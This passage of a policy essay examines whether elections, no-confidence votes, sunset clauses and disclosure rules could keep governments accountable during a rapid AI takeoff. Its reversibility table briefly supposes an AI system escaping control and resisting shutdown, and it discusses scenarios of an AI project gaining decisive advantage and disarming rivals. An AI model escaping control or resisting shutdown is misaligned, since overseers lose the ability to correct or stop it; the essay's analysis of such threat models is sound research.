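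Assuming a random start is reasonable for someone with no idea when a takeoff will begin, and forecasts of that date vary widely. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, while Kokotajlo (2026) gives Lifland's new median as mid-2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The simpler model's author points out that changing one setting in the larger model can move its forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

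Anyone who trusts one of these dates can check the calendar instead of using d/T. A six-month takeoff that began at the start of July 2028 would include the presidential election in November but would end about three weeks before the inauguration. One that began in July 2030 would include only a congressional election. The year-long takeoff in *AI 2027* runs from January of an odd-numbered year to the following January, so it includes neither kind of election.

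A government may also have some control over when the takeoff starts. A president who directs the leading project could delay its fastest phase until the February after her inauguration. The next congressional election would then be 21 months away, and the next presidential election three years and nine months away. For a government that can do this, d/T overestimates the chance that an election comes in time, though fear of a foreign rival may prevent the government from waiting.

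An election held during a takeoff can still come too early or too late. Suppose voters need three months to find out what is happening, and the government decides five months in who will command the new systems. Voters could act on what they had learned before that decision only if an election fell in the two months between. With elections every four years, the chance of that is 2/48, or about 4%.

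But if a takeoff starts at a random time, the next presidential election is on average only two years away. The prospect of that election might restrain a first-term president, even if the takeoff ends before it.

### Two imagined elections in 2028

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one where the government slows AI development, the takeoff stretches into 2028 and there is a presidential election. A committee of company executives and government officials, including the President, controls OpenBrain's AI. In March 2028, as the primaries begin, AI is voters' top concern and most of them want it to stop. The Vice President is running to succeed the President and trailing badly. He campaigns on having prevented a dangerous superintelligence, although the administration has been pushing AI forward.

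Superintelligence arrives in April, seven months before the vote. In July the United States and China agree to a treaty that their AI systems negotiated, and the Vice President's poll ratings rise sharply. His opponent wants Congress to control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, which mostly satisfies the public, and he wins easily in November.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the vote happens on schedule and the campaign is fairly even. The committee could have given one candidate the world's best campaign adviser, but it gives both parties the same access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly because members fear whistleblowers and expect that Congress, the courts and the public would object to anything else. The committee keeps the election fair and the Vice President changes his message because they anticipate how others will react, but this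 doesn't give voters or Congress control of the AI. By the time anyone votes, the arms build-up is over, the treaty is in force and the committee is running the most powerful technology in the world.

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as fiction, so it can't show that a real election would go the same way. The election's outcome depends on a treaty that suddenly makes the government popular. Without the treaty, the candidate who wanted congressional control might have won, and he would have taken office nine months after superintelligence arrived. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee would have obeyed him.

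The AI Futures Project imagined a different 2028 election in its next scenario, *AI 2040*. According to the company blog SmarterX, AI dominates that presidential race too, but the candidates are arguing about what to do next. One plan is a slowdown through international cooperation, with checks on compliance. Another is to confront China with an American-led coalition. While the scenario was still in preparation, Lifland told AXRP that AGI would probably arrive in it around 2030 by default. In that case, the 2028 vote would come before the takeoff, when voters could still choose between policies but would have to judge them without having seen a takeoff.

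### Removing a government between elections

In a parliamentary system, the government stays in office only while a majority in parliament tolerates it. On 7 May 1940, the House of Commons began a debate on Britain's failed military campaign in Norway. Neville Chamberlain's government won the vote the next day by 281 to 200, but its majority fell to 81 from the usual 200 or more, and about forty of its own supporters voted against it. Labour refused to join a coalition under Chamberlain. He resigned on 10 May, and Winston Churchill replaced him that evening, three days after the debate began. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, so Parliament was the only institution that could have changed the government in time.

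Other removals have taken anything from a week to nine months.

| Case | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1940: revolt in Parliament | Norway Debate opens | Churchill takes office | 3 |
| Spain, 2018: constructive vote of no confidence | Socialists file the motion | Pedro Sánchez takes office | 8 |
| West Germany, 1982: constructive vote of no confidence | Coalition breaks up | Parliament elects Helmut Kohl | 14 |
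| Britain, 2022: revolt in the governing party | Liz Truss's government announces its tax cuts | Truss leaves office | 32 |
| Britain, 1979: lost confidence vote, then an election | Government loses by one vote | Margaret Thatcher takes office | 37 |
| California, 2003: recall | Officials certify the petition | Arnold Schwarzenegger takes office | 117 |
| Germany, 2024–25: lost confidence vote, then an election | Coalition breaks up | Parliament elects Friedrich Merz | 181 |
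| United States, 1974: threatened impeachment | House authorises an inquiry | Richard Nixon resigns | 184 |
| Brazil, 2015–16: impeachment | Speaker accepts the request | Senate removes Dilma Rousseff | 273 |

The starting points are not strictly comparable, because a petition or a party revolt begins before any official step, but the differences in duration are large. The three fastest removals would take up less than a tenth of a six-month takeoff, while the three slowest would last about as long as the takeoff or longer. If technology were advancing at ten times its normal pace, it would make about five months of ordinary progress in the time West Germany took to replace its chancellor in 1982, and about five years of ordinary progress in the time the United States took to remove its president in 1974.

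The German case used a constructive vote of no confidence, under which parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor. The constitution requires just 48 hours between the motion and the vote. The country always has a government, which would be valuable in a takeoff, and the new chancellor doesn't have to wait for an election. However, the chancellor's opponents must agree on a replacement. A majority that opposed the government's AI policy could still fail to remove the chancellor if half of its members wanted to go faster and the other half wanted to stop. The German parliament has replaced a chancellor this way only once.

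When a government loses a confidence vote and an election follows, it usually stays on as a caretaker. Olaf Scholz remained chancellor for six months after his coalition collapsed in November 2024, while the parties campaigned and then negotiated a new coalition. A caretaker normally avoids major new decisions, but that custom might not hold if the leading AI project reached a critical point during the campaign.

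Presidential systems are slower to remove a leader because the president has a separate mandate from the voters for a fixed term. Linz considered this rigidity one of the main dangers of presidential systems. A parliament can dismiss a prime minister because it has lost confidence in her judgement, but Congress can remove a US president only for "high crimes and misdemeanors". Removal requires a majority vote in the House to impeach and a two-thirds vote in the Senate to convict, and the Senate has never convicted a president. A reckless but lawful decision about AI might not count as an impeachable offence.

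Some constitutions allow faster action against presidents. Peru's Congress can declare a president morally unfit by a two-thirds vote, and in December 2022 it removed Pedro Castillo within hours of his attempt to dissolve Congress. In some countries impeachment suspends the president until the trial is over. This happened to Brazil's Dilma Rousseff 162 days after proceedings began, and to South Korea's president in 2024. In France, parliament can remove the prime minister in days, but the president keeps command of the armed forces. An official whom parliament can't dismiss may likewise control the AI project.

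The United States has one quicker route. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president takes over at once. If the president disputes this, both houses of Congress must back the vice president by a two-thirds vote, usually within 21 days. This part of the amendment exists for incapacitated presidents, and nobody has ever used it. It also depends on people the president chose.

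A recall lets voters force an early vote by petition. Americans can't recall a president or a member of Congress, but several states allow voters to recall governors. In California, organisers have up to 160 days to collect signatures, which is most of a six-month takeoff. After the petition to recall Governor Gray Davis was certified in 2003, he stayed in office for nearly four more months. A recall would be little use in a six-month takeoff, though it might work in a two-year one.

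Early elections can be much quicker. Japan voted 18 days after its prime minister dissolved the lower house in October 2024, and France voted 21 days after Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024. But in many countries the government chooses the date. A government with advance knowledge of its own AI project could call the vote after announcing a new medicine and before releasing a system that its advisers thought dangerous. An early election therefore helps voters most when parliament can force it against the government's wishes.

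These procedures begin only when enough legislators know something is wrong. The defeat in Norway was public within weeks, and members of Parliament who had served in uniform spoke about it in the debate. Nixon won re-election by a landslide in November 1972, five months after the Watergate burglary, because most of what later forced him out was still secret. Legislators in the governing party also tend to protect their leader, who controls jobs and can threaten their careers. Even so, a parliamentary country with a well-informed legislature could change its government several times during a six-month takeoff, so the first premise is much weaker there than in the United States.

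### A project run by several states

Several democracies might share control of the leading AI project. In *AI 2027*, diplomats consider merging the American and Chinese efforts into one international body, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat or the physics laboratory CERN, but neither country will agree. An alliance of democracies would be easier to hold accountable, since its members hold elections at different times.

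Suppose five members each hold an election every four years, on independent schedules. The chance that at least one election falls within a six-month takeoff is about 49% (1 − 0.875^5), compared with 12.5% for a single country. If the members spaced their elections evenly, one would take place every 9.6 months and the chance would rise to 62.5%.

However, each election affects only one member's vote, and the incumbent may win. If half of all elections brought in a new government, the chance that at least one member would get a new government during the takeoff would be only 28%. The chance that three of the five members would hold elections in that time, enough to replace a majority, is less than 2%.

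One new government's influence would depend on the project's voting rules. If the members had to agree unanimously before training a more powerful system, it could stop the project alone. Under majority rule, it would matter only when the others were evenly split. Some members might also have more votes than others. The American company Comsat began with about 61% of the votes in Intelsat in the 1960s, so no other member's election could have overturned its decisions. If an AI project had similar rules, in practice only American elections could change its decisions.

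The members would also need some physical control over the computing power, because if it were all in one country, that country's government could ignore a vote it had lost. Spreading the data centres across several countries or requiring several members to authorise a training run would make this harder. A veto could slow the project in an emergency, which its supporters might consider an advantage but its military planners probably would not.

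### Slowing the takeoff

Governments or companies could slow down AI instead of making elections faster. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for measures to gain "an extra year or two". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating on pace across the industry, and then between countries.

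Lengthening the takeoff itself by a year or two would make it much more likely to include an election. For a six-month takeoff, the chance of including a US presidential election would rise from 12.5% to 37.5% with one extra year and 62.5% with two. The chance of also including the inauguration would rise from 7% to 32% with one extra year and 57% with two. The takeoff would have a 75% chance of including a congressional election with one extra year, and would be certain to include one with two.

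A delay before the takeoff starts, by contrast, moves the takeoff to another part of the electoral cycle without making it any longer. If a six-month takeoff would otherwise begin in July 2028, a one-year delay would move it to July 2029, when the next presidential election would be more than three years away. Voters in 2028 might know more about AI than they would have otherwise, and could choose a president with that in mind. But they would lose the chance to vote while the takeoff was happening. A slowdown would help elections most if it applied to the most dangerous phase, when the pressure to keep going is also greatest.

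The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's July 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Before then, Americans would elect a president in 2028, 2032 and 2036. A government that handled AI badly in its first term could lose the next election, and its successor would still have years to change course.

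The difficulty is getting competitors to slow down together. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues tried for some time to write an ending to *AI 2027* in which the world had enough time to make AI safe, but struggled to find political assumptions that seemed realistic. In the ending they published, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and loses its lead over China. The President restores that lead by forcing other American AI companies to give up most of their computing power, which puts even more of the technology under a single committee.

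That kind of slowdown gives voters a little more time but leaves them with a more powerful government to control. An agreement between rival states would avoid this problem, provided each could check that the other was complying. The agreement would also need to survive elections, because voters could use the extra time to elect a candidate who campaigned on abandoning it and racing ahead to a fast takeoff.

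## Which decisions a new government could undo

If an election comes too late to prevent a decision, the winner may still be able to reverse it. The argument's second premise, that the winner can't, is plainly wrong about some decisions a government might make during a takeoff and right about others.

The table groups decisions by what a new government would have to do to undo them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers.

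| Group | Decision or event | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Executive order | The new president's signature, then some months of work in the agencies |
| Reversible | Voluntary accord with AI companies | An announcement |
| Reversible | Annual budget for an AI project | A vote in the legislature, though money already spent is gone |
| Costly to reverse | Data-centre contract | Compensation for the contractor and a new use for the site |
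| Costly to reverse | AI systems in place of civil servants | Hiring and training thousands of people while the AI keeps doing the work |
| Costly to reverse | Military procurement | Cancellation payments, and years to rebuild whatever the new systems replaced |
| Costly to reverse | State shareholding in an AI company | A sale, perhaps at a loss, to a buyer the government trusts |
| Irreversible or nearly so | Published or stolen model weights | Deleting every copy in the world, including those nobody knows about |
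| Irreversible or nearly so | An AI system that escapes control | Finding and shutting down every copy, possibly against its resistance |
| Irreversible or nearly so | A rival state disarmed | Letting it rearm, and persuading it that this won't happen again |
| Irreversible or nearly so | A war | A peace settlement, which cannot bring back the dead |

The legal form of a decision is a poor guide to how long its effects will last. A president could sign an order allowing a company to publish the weights of its best model. Her successor could easily revoke the order, but people all over the world would already have copies of the weights.

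Faster technological progress also moves decisions down the table by making them harder to undo. Suppose a government replaces 10,000 tax officials with AI, and its successor can hire and train 500 people a month. Restoring the old workforce would take 20 months, which is tolerable in ordinary times. But if technology were advancing at ten times its normal pace, nearly 17 years of ordinary progress would happen in those 20 months, and the restored tax office would be dealing with a very different economy.

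An irreversible event can matter less as time passes. A model stolen at the start of a takeoff might be obsolete for most purposes a few months later, although one that could help design a pathogen would stay dangerous. Theft and escape differ from everything else in the table because no government chooses them. But a government does choose how much to spend on security and how much risk to run, and voters can judge it for negligence even though they can't repair the damage.

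### How Trump revoked Biden's AI order

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order is one line in a list of 78 orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump ordered his advisers to review everything officials had done under Biden's order. He also ordered agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda.

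Trump didn't need Congress to revoke Biden's AI order, because a president can generally revoke any earlier executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. The order was also less than fifteen months old, and the agencies that had carried it out now worked for Trump. Revoking it didn't require dismantling anything or moving anyone, whereas Obama's order to close Guantánamo depended on moving the detainees.

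Biden's other AI order, on infrastructure, lasted longer under Trump. Biden signed it six days before leaving office, and Trump revoked it in July 2025, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces notes to the US legal code. Trump may have been in less of a hurry because he also wanted more data centres.

One president can easily revoke an executive order, and the next can restore it. Within a month of taking office, Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each reversed the previous policy on what federal contractors had to tell workers about their union rights. A government that wants its AI policy to survive a change of party therefore has reason to seek something more durable than an executive order.

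### Using debt to bind a successor

Economists have studied governments that deliberately constrain their successors, and public debt is their main example. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, model a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows that a government wanting more will replace it. If the conservatives cut taxes and borrow, their successor has to repay the debt and has less left to spend. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would choose if each held power throughout.

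The conservatives' borrowing keeps taxes too low now and makes them too high later, which harms the economy more than steady taxes would. A "stubborn" government accepts this harm because it cares more about holding spending down. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, Pettersson Lidbom (1997) explains that a left-wing government that expects to lose instead raises taxes and pays off debt, so that its successor has money available and is tempted to spend it.

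*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987 working paper, published in a journal in 1990) models parties that disagree about what to buy rather than how much to spend. If one party cares only about defence and the other only about welfare, the defence party can borrow today and spend the money on defence. If it then loses the election, the repayments come out of welfare spending, which it doesn't value.

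Suppose each extra billion of debt will later harm the defence party by 0.4 through higher taxes, whoever is in office, and by another 0.8 through lost defence spending, but only if the party is in office. The party then expects harm of 1.2 if it is certain of re-election and 0.4 if it is certain of defeat. If the billion is worth 1 to the party today, it borrows whenever its chance of re-election is below 75%. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, debt likewise grows as defeat becomes more likely and as the parties become more polarised.

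Pettersson Lidbom tested both theories on 277 Swedish municipalities, which held elections every three years. Right-wing governments certain to lose had 15% more debt than those certain to stay, while left-wing governments certain to lose had 11% less, as Persson and Svensson would predict. He found four earlier studies, none with systematic evidence of strategic debt, but they relied on American data with few elections or on countries that were very different from one another. He estimated the fear of defeat from how often control of each municipality had changed, so his result would be misleading if politically unstable places borrowed differently for some other reason.

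A government could use AI investments in the same way. If it wanted rapid development and expected to lose to a party that would slow down, it could sign ten-year contracts for computing power and retire the military units that AI weapons had replaced. A cautious government that expected to lose to a party that favored rapid development could sign a treaty limiting the size of training runs. Either government would have more reason to do this as its poll ratings fell, and would still have reason to hurry between losing the election and handing over power.

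The comparison with debt has limits. Alesina and Tabellini assume that every government repays what its predecessors borrowed. Governments usually do, partly because they will want to borrow again. Lenders would not punish a new president for switching off a data centre, but the contractor might sue.

More importantly, debt leaves a successor with less to spend, whereas an AI project gives her more power. She can retrain its systems and use them for purposes their builders would hate. A government that fears its opponents may therefore build less, or support strict limits on what any president can do with the project. This fear restrains a government most while the result of the next election is in doubt, because each party can then imagine the other in charge. It fails as a restraint if the outgoing leader can make the systems obey her personally.

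### Whether the first project would settle everything

Some people accept an extreme version of the second premise, in which whoever first builds superintelligence decides everything afterwards. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note that its author describes as work in progress, sets out how the first project to build AGI might become a world government.

The argument assumes that developers can make AI do what they intend. The first project to build AGI then has to choose a constitution, the principles its systems follow, and the obvious choice is to give its own governing board the final say. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Forethought suggests that the project might rapidly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage anyone else's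 attempt to build superintelligence. Nobody could force it to hand power back, though it could choose to.

Forethought acknowledges that this is speculative, and that the outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders. If technology were advancing at ten times its normal pace, a project six months ahead would have the equivalent of a five-year lead at the normal pace. A rival moving at the same pace would still reach the same point six months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then or prevent the rival from catching up.

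Six months is a short time to build an army. AI-run factories that began with 1% of a rival's military production would need between six and seven doublings to match it. That would take about seven months if output doubled every month, 20 months if it doubled every three months, and more than six years if it doubled every year. Even with monthly doubling, which is far faster than anything in industrial history, the factories would catch up slightly too late.

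A government would not start from 1%, though, because it already has armed forces and can direct existing factories. It might also use cyberattacks or persuasion, which need little new machinery. Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle, because a state with missiles on submarines could retaliate against a far more advanced enemy. The leading project would have to disable almost all of those missiles at once, and no one knows whether even superintelligent AI could do that.

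Rivals could also intervene earlier. Forethought notes that they might threaten war, or withhold essential parts for making chips, until the leader gave them access to the model weights. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure. A decisive advantage therefore looks possible if progress is very fast, continues for a long time and depends little on others, but a six-month lead alone probably wouldn't be enough.

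Even if the project gained power over other countries, voters at home might still be able to control it. If the law lets a new president replace the governing board, she inherits the project's advantage over other countries and can change the constitution that the AI systems follow. She cannot reverse what the project has already done abroad, such as disarming a rival or starting a war. She might also keep the advantage for herself, in which case the election would have changed little except who held it.

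### The value of waiting

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let its most capable AI operate outside a secured data centre, where it could make copies that nobody could recall. The government thinks there is a 60% chance that this is safe, in which case the country gains 10, and a 40% chance that it isn't, in which case the country loses 12. The expected value of going ahead now is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2.

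If the government waits six months, tests will show whether the AI is safe, but the gain will have shrunk from 10 to 9. It will go ahead only if the tests show the AI is safe, which has a 0.6 chance, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 9, or 5.4. If it could recall an unsafe AI with a loss of only 1, going ahead immediately would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1, or 5.6, which is better than waiting. This is why a government can experiment with decisions it can undo but should be slow to make the others. Real tests would be less conclusive, which would reduce the value of waiting but not remove it.

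The Cuban missile crisis gives some idea of how extra time can help decision-makers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, as writing that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The crisis lasted thirteen days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted about 31 hours.

Tests can't settle how to share the income from AI, or whether machines should ever command weapons, because people will disagree about these questions even when they agree on the facts. If a government leaves them open until after an election, the country can decide them according to what most people want. The country benefits from waiting, but the government may not. Ministers who expect to lose know that their opponents will make the choice, so they have the same motive to act early as Alesina and Tabellini's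 defence party.

Delay can also be harmful in a race. Suppose waiting six months in the earlier example carries some risk that a hostile state will take the lead, which would be a loss of 20. Waiting is then better only if that risk is below 21%. Officials have an incentive to exaggerate the risk because it justifies what they already wanted to do, and voters usually can't check the intelligence behind it.

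However, the rival's behaviour depends partly on the leader's. Forethought warns that countries outside the leading project might steal its weights, neglect safety or launch military strikes to avoid living under a world government. It recommends offering them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. If those promises worked, the race would be less dangerous, so waiting would be less risky.

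Forethought also suggests that several democracies should run the project under an interim agreement, which they would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Intelsat began this way in 1964, and its permanent agreements took effect in 1973. Renegotiation would be much harder if one member had become powerful enough by then not to need the others.

### Sunset clauses

Lauenroth (2025) explains in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that sunset clauses, which give laws an expiry date, make it easier for the US Congress to take back powers it has given the president. Congress can take back a permanent power only by passing a new law. The president will probably veto that law, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override her. If the power has an expiry date, Congress can end it by doing nothing, and the president has to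 explain why she still needs it.

Expiry dates can also keep a power from the next government. The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the US government, and John Adams's administration used it against supporters of Thomas Jefferson. As Prospect magazine notes, the act expired on the last day of Adams's presidency. Jefferson, his successor, therefore could not use it against Adams's supporters.

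In practice, legislators often renew such laws. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a controversial surveillance power, was due to expire at the end of 2023. Congress extended it to April 2024, then renewed it in the early hours after it lapsed. Lauenroth regards the arguments around these renewals as evidence that sunset clauses make Congress deliberate. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, thinks the clauses do more harm than good. She argues that they have not led Congress to reconsider counterterrorism laws seriously, partly because the president has so much influence over counterterrorism. She also argues that they make bad laws easier to pass, because doubters can reassure themselves that the law is temporary.

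Berman's objection would be especially serious in a takeoff. Supporters of sunset clauses hope that legislators will think more calmly once the crisis has passed, but AI systems would probably be more powerful and more alarming when the law expired than when it passed. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) found that sunset clauses often fail to end emergency laws, and considers proper reviews of those laws central to making the clauses work. For an AI project, useful reviews would need people with access to the systems and would have to happen every few weeks, since a six-month takeoff would be over long before a two-year sunset clause expired.

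Even a well-timed sunset clause ends only legal authority. If Congress lets a president's power to direct an AI company expire, the company must stop taking her orders, but the systems it built for her will still exist. Sunset clauses therefore help with powers and budgets but can do very little about stolen model weights or a war.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter scheme in 2004, with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could use emergency powers without the legislature's approval for a week, or for two weeks if it had to be recalled. A simple majority could then extend them for two or three months. A further two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, the next 70%, and every later one 80%. Opposition members would hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, with full access to government documents.

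Ackerman wanted emergencies to end even if a loyal majority wanted to continue them. As the threshold for renewal rises, smaller and smaller minorities can block it, so the government has to keep its opponents satisfied and use its powers carefully. Legislators who first voted for the emergency can later vote against it without looking weak. One of his models was ancient Rome, where a dictator could serve for only six months and the consul who appointed him could not choose himself. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years, none of whom stayed past the limit.

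The timetable is too slow for a fast takeoff. If Congress were in session and the first extension lasted two months, the 80% requirement would begin after a little more than six months, too late for a six-month takeoff. Shortening each step to two weeks would bring the requirement forward to about the seventh week. But the scheme also assumes that the danger fades, as it usually does after a terrorist attack. In a takeoff the danger might be greatest in the seventh week, and just over a fifth of the legislators could then end powers that the country needed, or demand favours for their votes.

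Ackerman's rule on information seems easier to adopt than the thresholds, which would have to be in the constitution because a simple majority could repeal an ordinary law that set them. An opposition that can see the project's test results has some chance of recognising an irreversible step before the government takes it.

### Holding irreversible steps until after a vote

A more direct approach would make the government wait for an election before taking certain steps. Several European countries already require this for constitutional amendments. In Sweden, parliament must normally approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters who dislike it can elect a parliament that will reject it. Finland has a similar rule, but a two-thirds majority can pass an amendment without waiting for an election if five-sixths of the votes cast in parliament declare it urgent.

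A country could apply the Finnish rule to a short list of AI decisions, such as publishing the weights of its most capable model, putting nuclear weapons under AI control or using AI to disarm another state. The government would have to wait until after the next election unless it could persuade most of the opposition that waiting was too dangerous. The list would need to be short and specific, since a rule covering all "irreversible" decisions would lead to arguments about what counted.

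If elections were held every four years, the wait would average two years, which would be a serious disadvantage in a race. Parliament could shorten it by calling an early election, and the exception would cover a genuine emergency. In the United States, a departing president might ignore the rule. Physical controls would make this harder. For example, the project could split the keys needed to release the weights between the government and the opposition, so that neither could release the weights alone.

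## What voters can know, and who can influence them

Making a government wait for an election helps only if voters know what it is waiting to do. The argument's third premise is that a government need not fear the next vote during a takeoff, and one reason might be that voters know too little to judge what the government is doing. Governments have kept enormous projects secret through an election, and they can also influence what voters hear about things they can't keep secret.

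### The atomic bomb and the elections of 1942 and 1944

The United States held two national elections while it was building the atomic bomb. Voters elected a new Congress in November 1942, a month before physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. They gave Franklin Roosevelt a fourth term in November 1944, when the bomb program's huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State were already running. The bomb played no part in either campaign because almost nobody who might have raised it knew about it.

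The Manhattan Project was kept secret despite its size. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts its workforce at about 130,000 at its peak and compares it to the American car industry. Many of these people learned what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Atomic Archive regards the secrecy as an advantage because officials could make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations", which include elections.

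Harry Truman came close to finding out. As a senator he led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. According to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, the general in charge of the project had the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigation. Truman agreed. The next year he became Roosevelt's running mate, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation says he learned the details only after Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Voters had elected the man who would decide whether to use the bomb when neither they nor he knew what it was. (Aschenbrenner's remark that the vice president was ignorant of the project is true of Truman, but his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had known since 1941.)

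A few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. The National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* explains that the leaders of the House and Senate hid the money in larger spending bills and told colleagues it was for the war effort and not to be questioned. By early 1945, other members were growing impatient with an expensive project they could learn nothing official about.

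Even an opponent who knows a secret may be unable to use it. Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate in 1944, had learned that the United States was reading coded Japanese messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He could have made this a powerful accusation against Roosevelt. But General George Marshall wrote to him that the country was still reading messages in those codes and that talking about them would get people killed, so Dewey kept the secret during the campaign, and he lost the election.

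Officials expected Congress and the public to judge them eventually. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that the Manhattan Project had cost almost two billion dollars and would face relentless investigation if it failed. This expectation gave officials a reason to produce a working bomb and show that it had been worth the money, but much less reason to ask whether the public would want them to use it. Roosevelt had died by the time voters first had a chance to respond, in November 1946, fifteen months after Hiroshima.

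### Keeping a secret AI project accountable

A government would find some parts of an AI project harder to hide than the Manhattan Project. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and the companies that build them have shareholders and competitors. But people can know where a data centre is without knowing what the systems inside it can do. And the few hundred researchers in the core team Aschenbrenner envisions would be much easier to keep quiet than the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers.

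Voters may not know what the best AI models can do even when a project isn't classified, because a company can use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If capabilities double every four months, as McGuire reported, a model that a company had held back for a year would be about eight times as capable as the last one the public tried. Voters would then be judging the government's AI policy by their experience with much weaker models.

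In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out that citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing, but that some policies citizens would support stop working once they become public. He argues that a democracy should decide openly which kinds of secret its government may keep. A police force can announce that it uses unmarked cars, for example, without saying which cars they are. A government could similarly disclose the existence of a secret AI project, its budget, the officials who oversee it and a list of things it may not do, without revealing the model weights or training methods. Similar disclosures about the Manhattan Project would have let Truman ask better questions when he was a senator.

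In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), Michael Colaresi argues more optimistically that a democracy can keep secrets during a crisis and still hold its leaders accountable, provided the truth comes out later. This requires legislators with real powers to investigate, laws that require the records to be released eventually, and a press that is free to publish them. The prospect of disclosure gives leaders less to gain from abusing secrecy and makes citizens more willing to support a policy they can't yet inspect.

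The restraint condition shows how much this could help. In the original example, the election deterred abuses worth up to 3.6 when voters were sure to learn of them, and none when voters never did. If voters have an even chance of learning the truth before the vote, p2 is 0.4 and the election deters abuses worth up to 1.8. Delayed disclosure can therefore help a lot, but only if the delay ends before the election. American rules automatically declassify most secret records after 25 years, which is much too late. If decisions were disclosed after eighteen months, voters would learn before the next election what a president had decided in roughly the first 27 months of her term. With a six-month delay, this would rise to about 39 months.

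Disclosure within six months might give a rival something useful, although the secrets of a takeoff would also go out of date unusually quickly. The larger problem is that Colaresi's argument assumes the leader still has something to lose when the truth comes out. If she has used the project to make herself secure by then, voters only learn what happened. Legislative oversight can work sooner, but legislators would need permission to warn the public and staff who understood the test results. Without that permission, they would be in the same position as Dewey.

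### Whether voters give credit for prevention

Voters who know what happened still have to decide whether the government deserves credit or blame for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared spending on natural disasters with county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not on preparation beforehand. They also estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A government that wanted votes would therefore spend far too little on preparation, and American governments did roughly that.

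Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued more broadly in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters punish governments for bad times even when the government could have done nothing about them. Sharks killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916, and Achen and Bartels calculated that the attacks cost President Woodrow Wilson about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November. They also found that droughts and floods cost the president's party votes throughout the twentieth century.

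Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reassessed the shark result in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), using data on fatal attacks across American history, and found little sign that these affected presidential elections. The New Jersey result also weakened when they made other reasonable choices about which places to compare. Achen and Bartels stood by their finding. Other research suggests that voters are less blind than that finding implies. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, in *Make It Rain?* (2011), found that voters punished presidents for severe weather damage but rewarded them considerably more for responding with a disaster declaration.

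The shark attack findings are a small part of the evidence, and the objections to them do not affect Healy and Malhotra's result. Voters can see a relief payment and connect it to the government, but they cannot see a flood that was prevented.

Voters would find it even harder to see that a government had prevented an AI disaster. Suppose a government discovers a fault in a new system three months before an election. Fixing it means delaying the release, which disappoints voters and loses the government one percentage point. If it releases the system anyway, there is a 10% chance of a serious accident before the election. The government would lose six points after an accident, but could win back two with a competent response. Releasing the system therefore loses it 0.4 points on average, so it does better at the polls by taking the risk. Delaying wins more votes only if the chance of an accident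 is above 25%.

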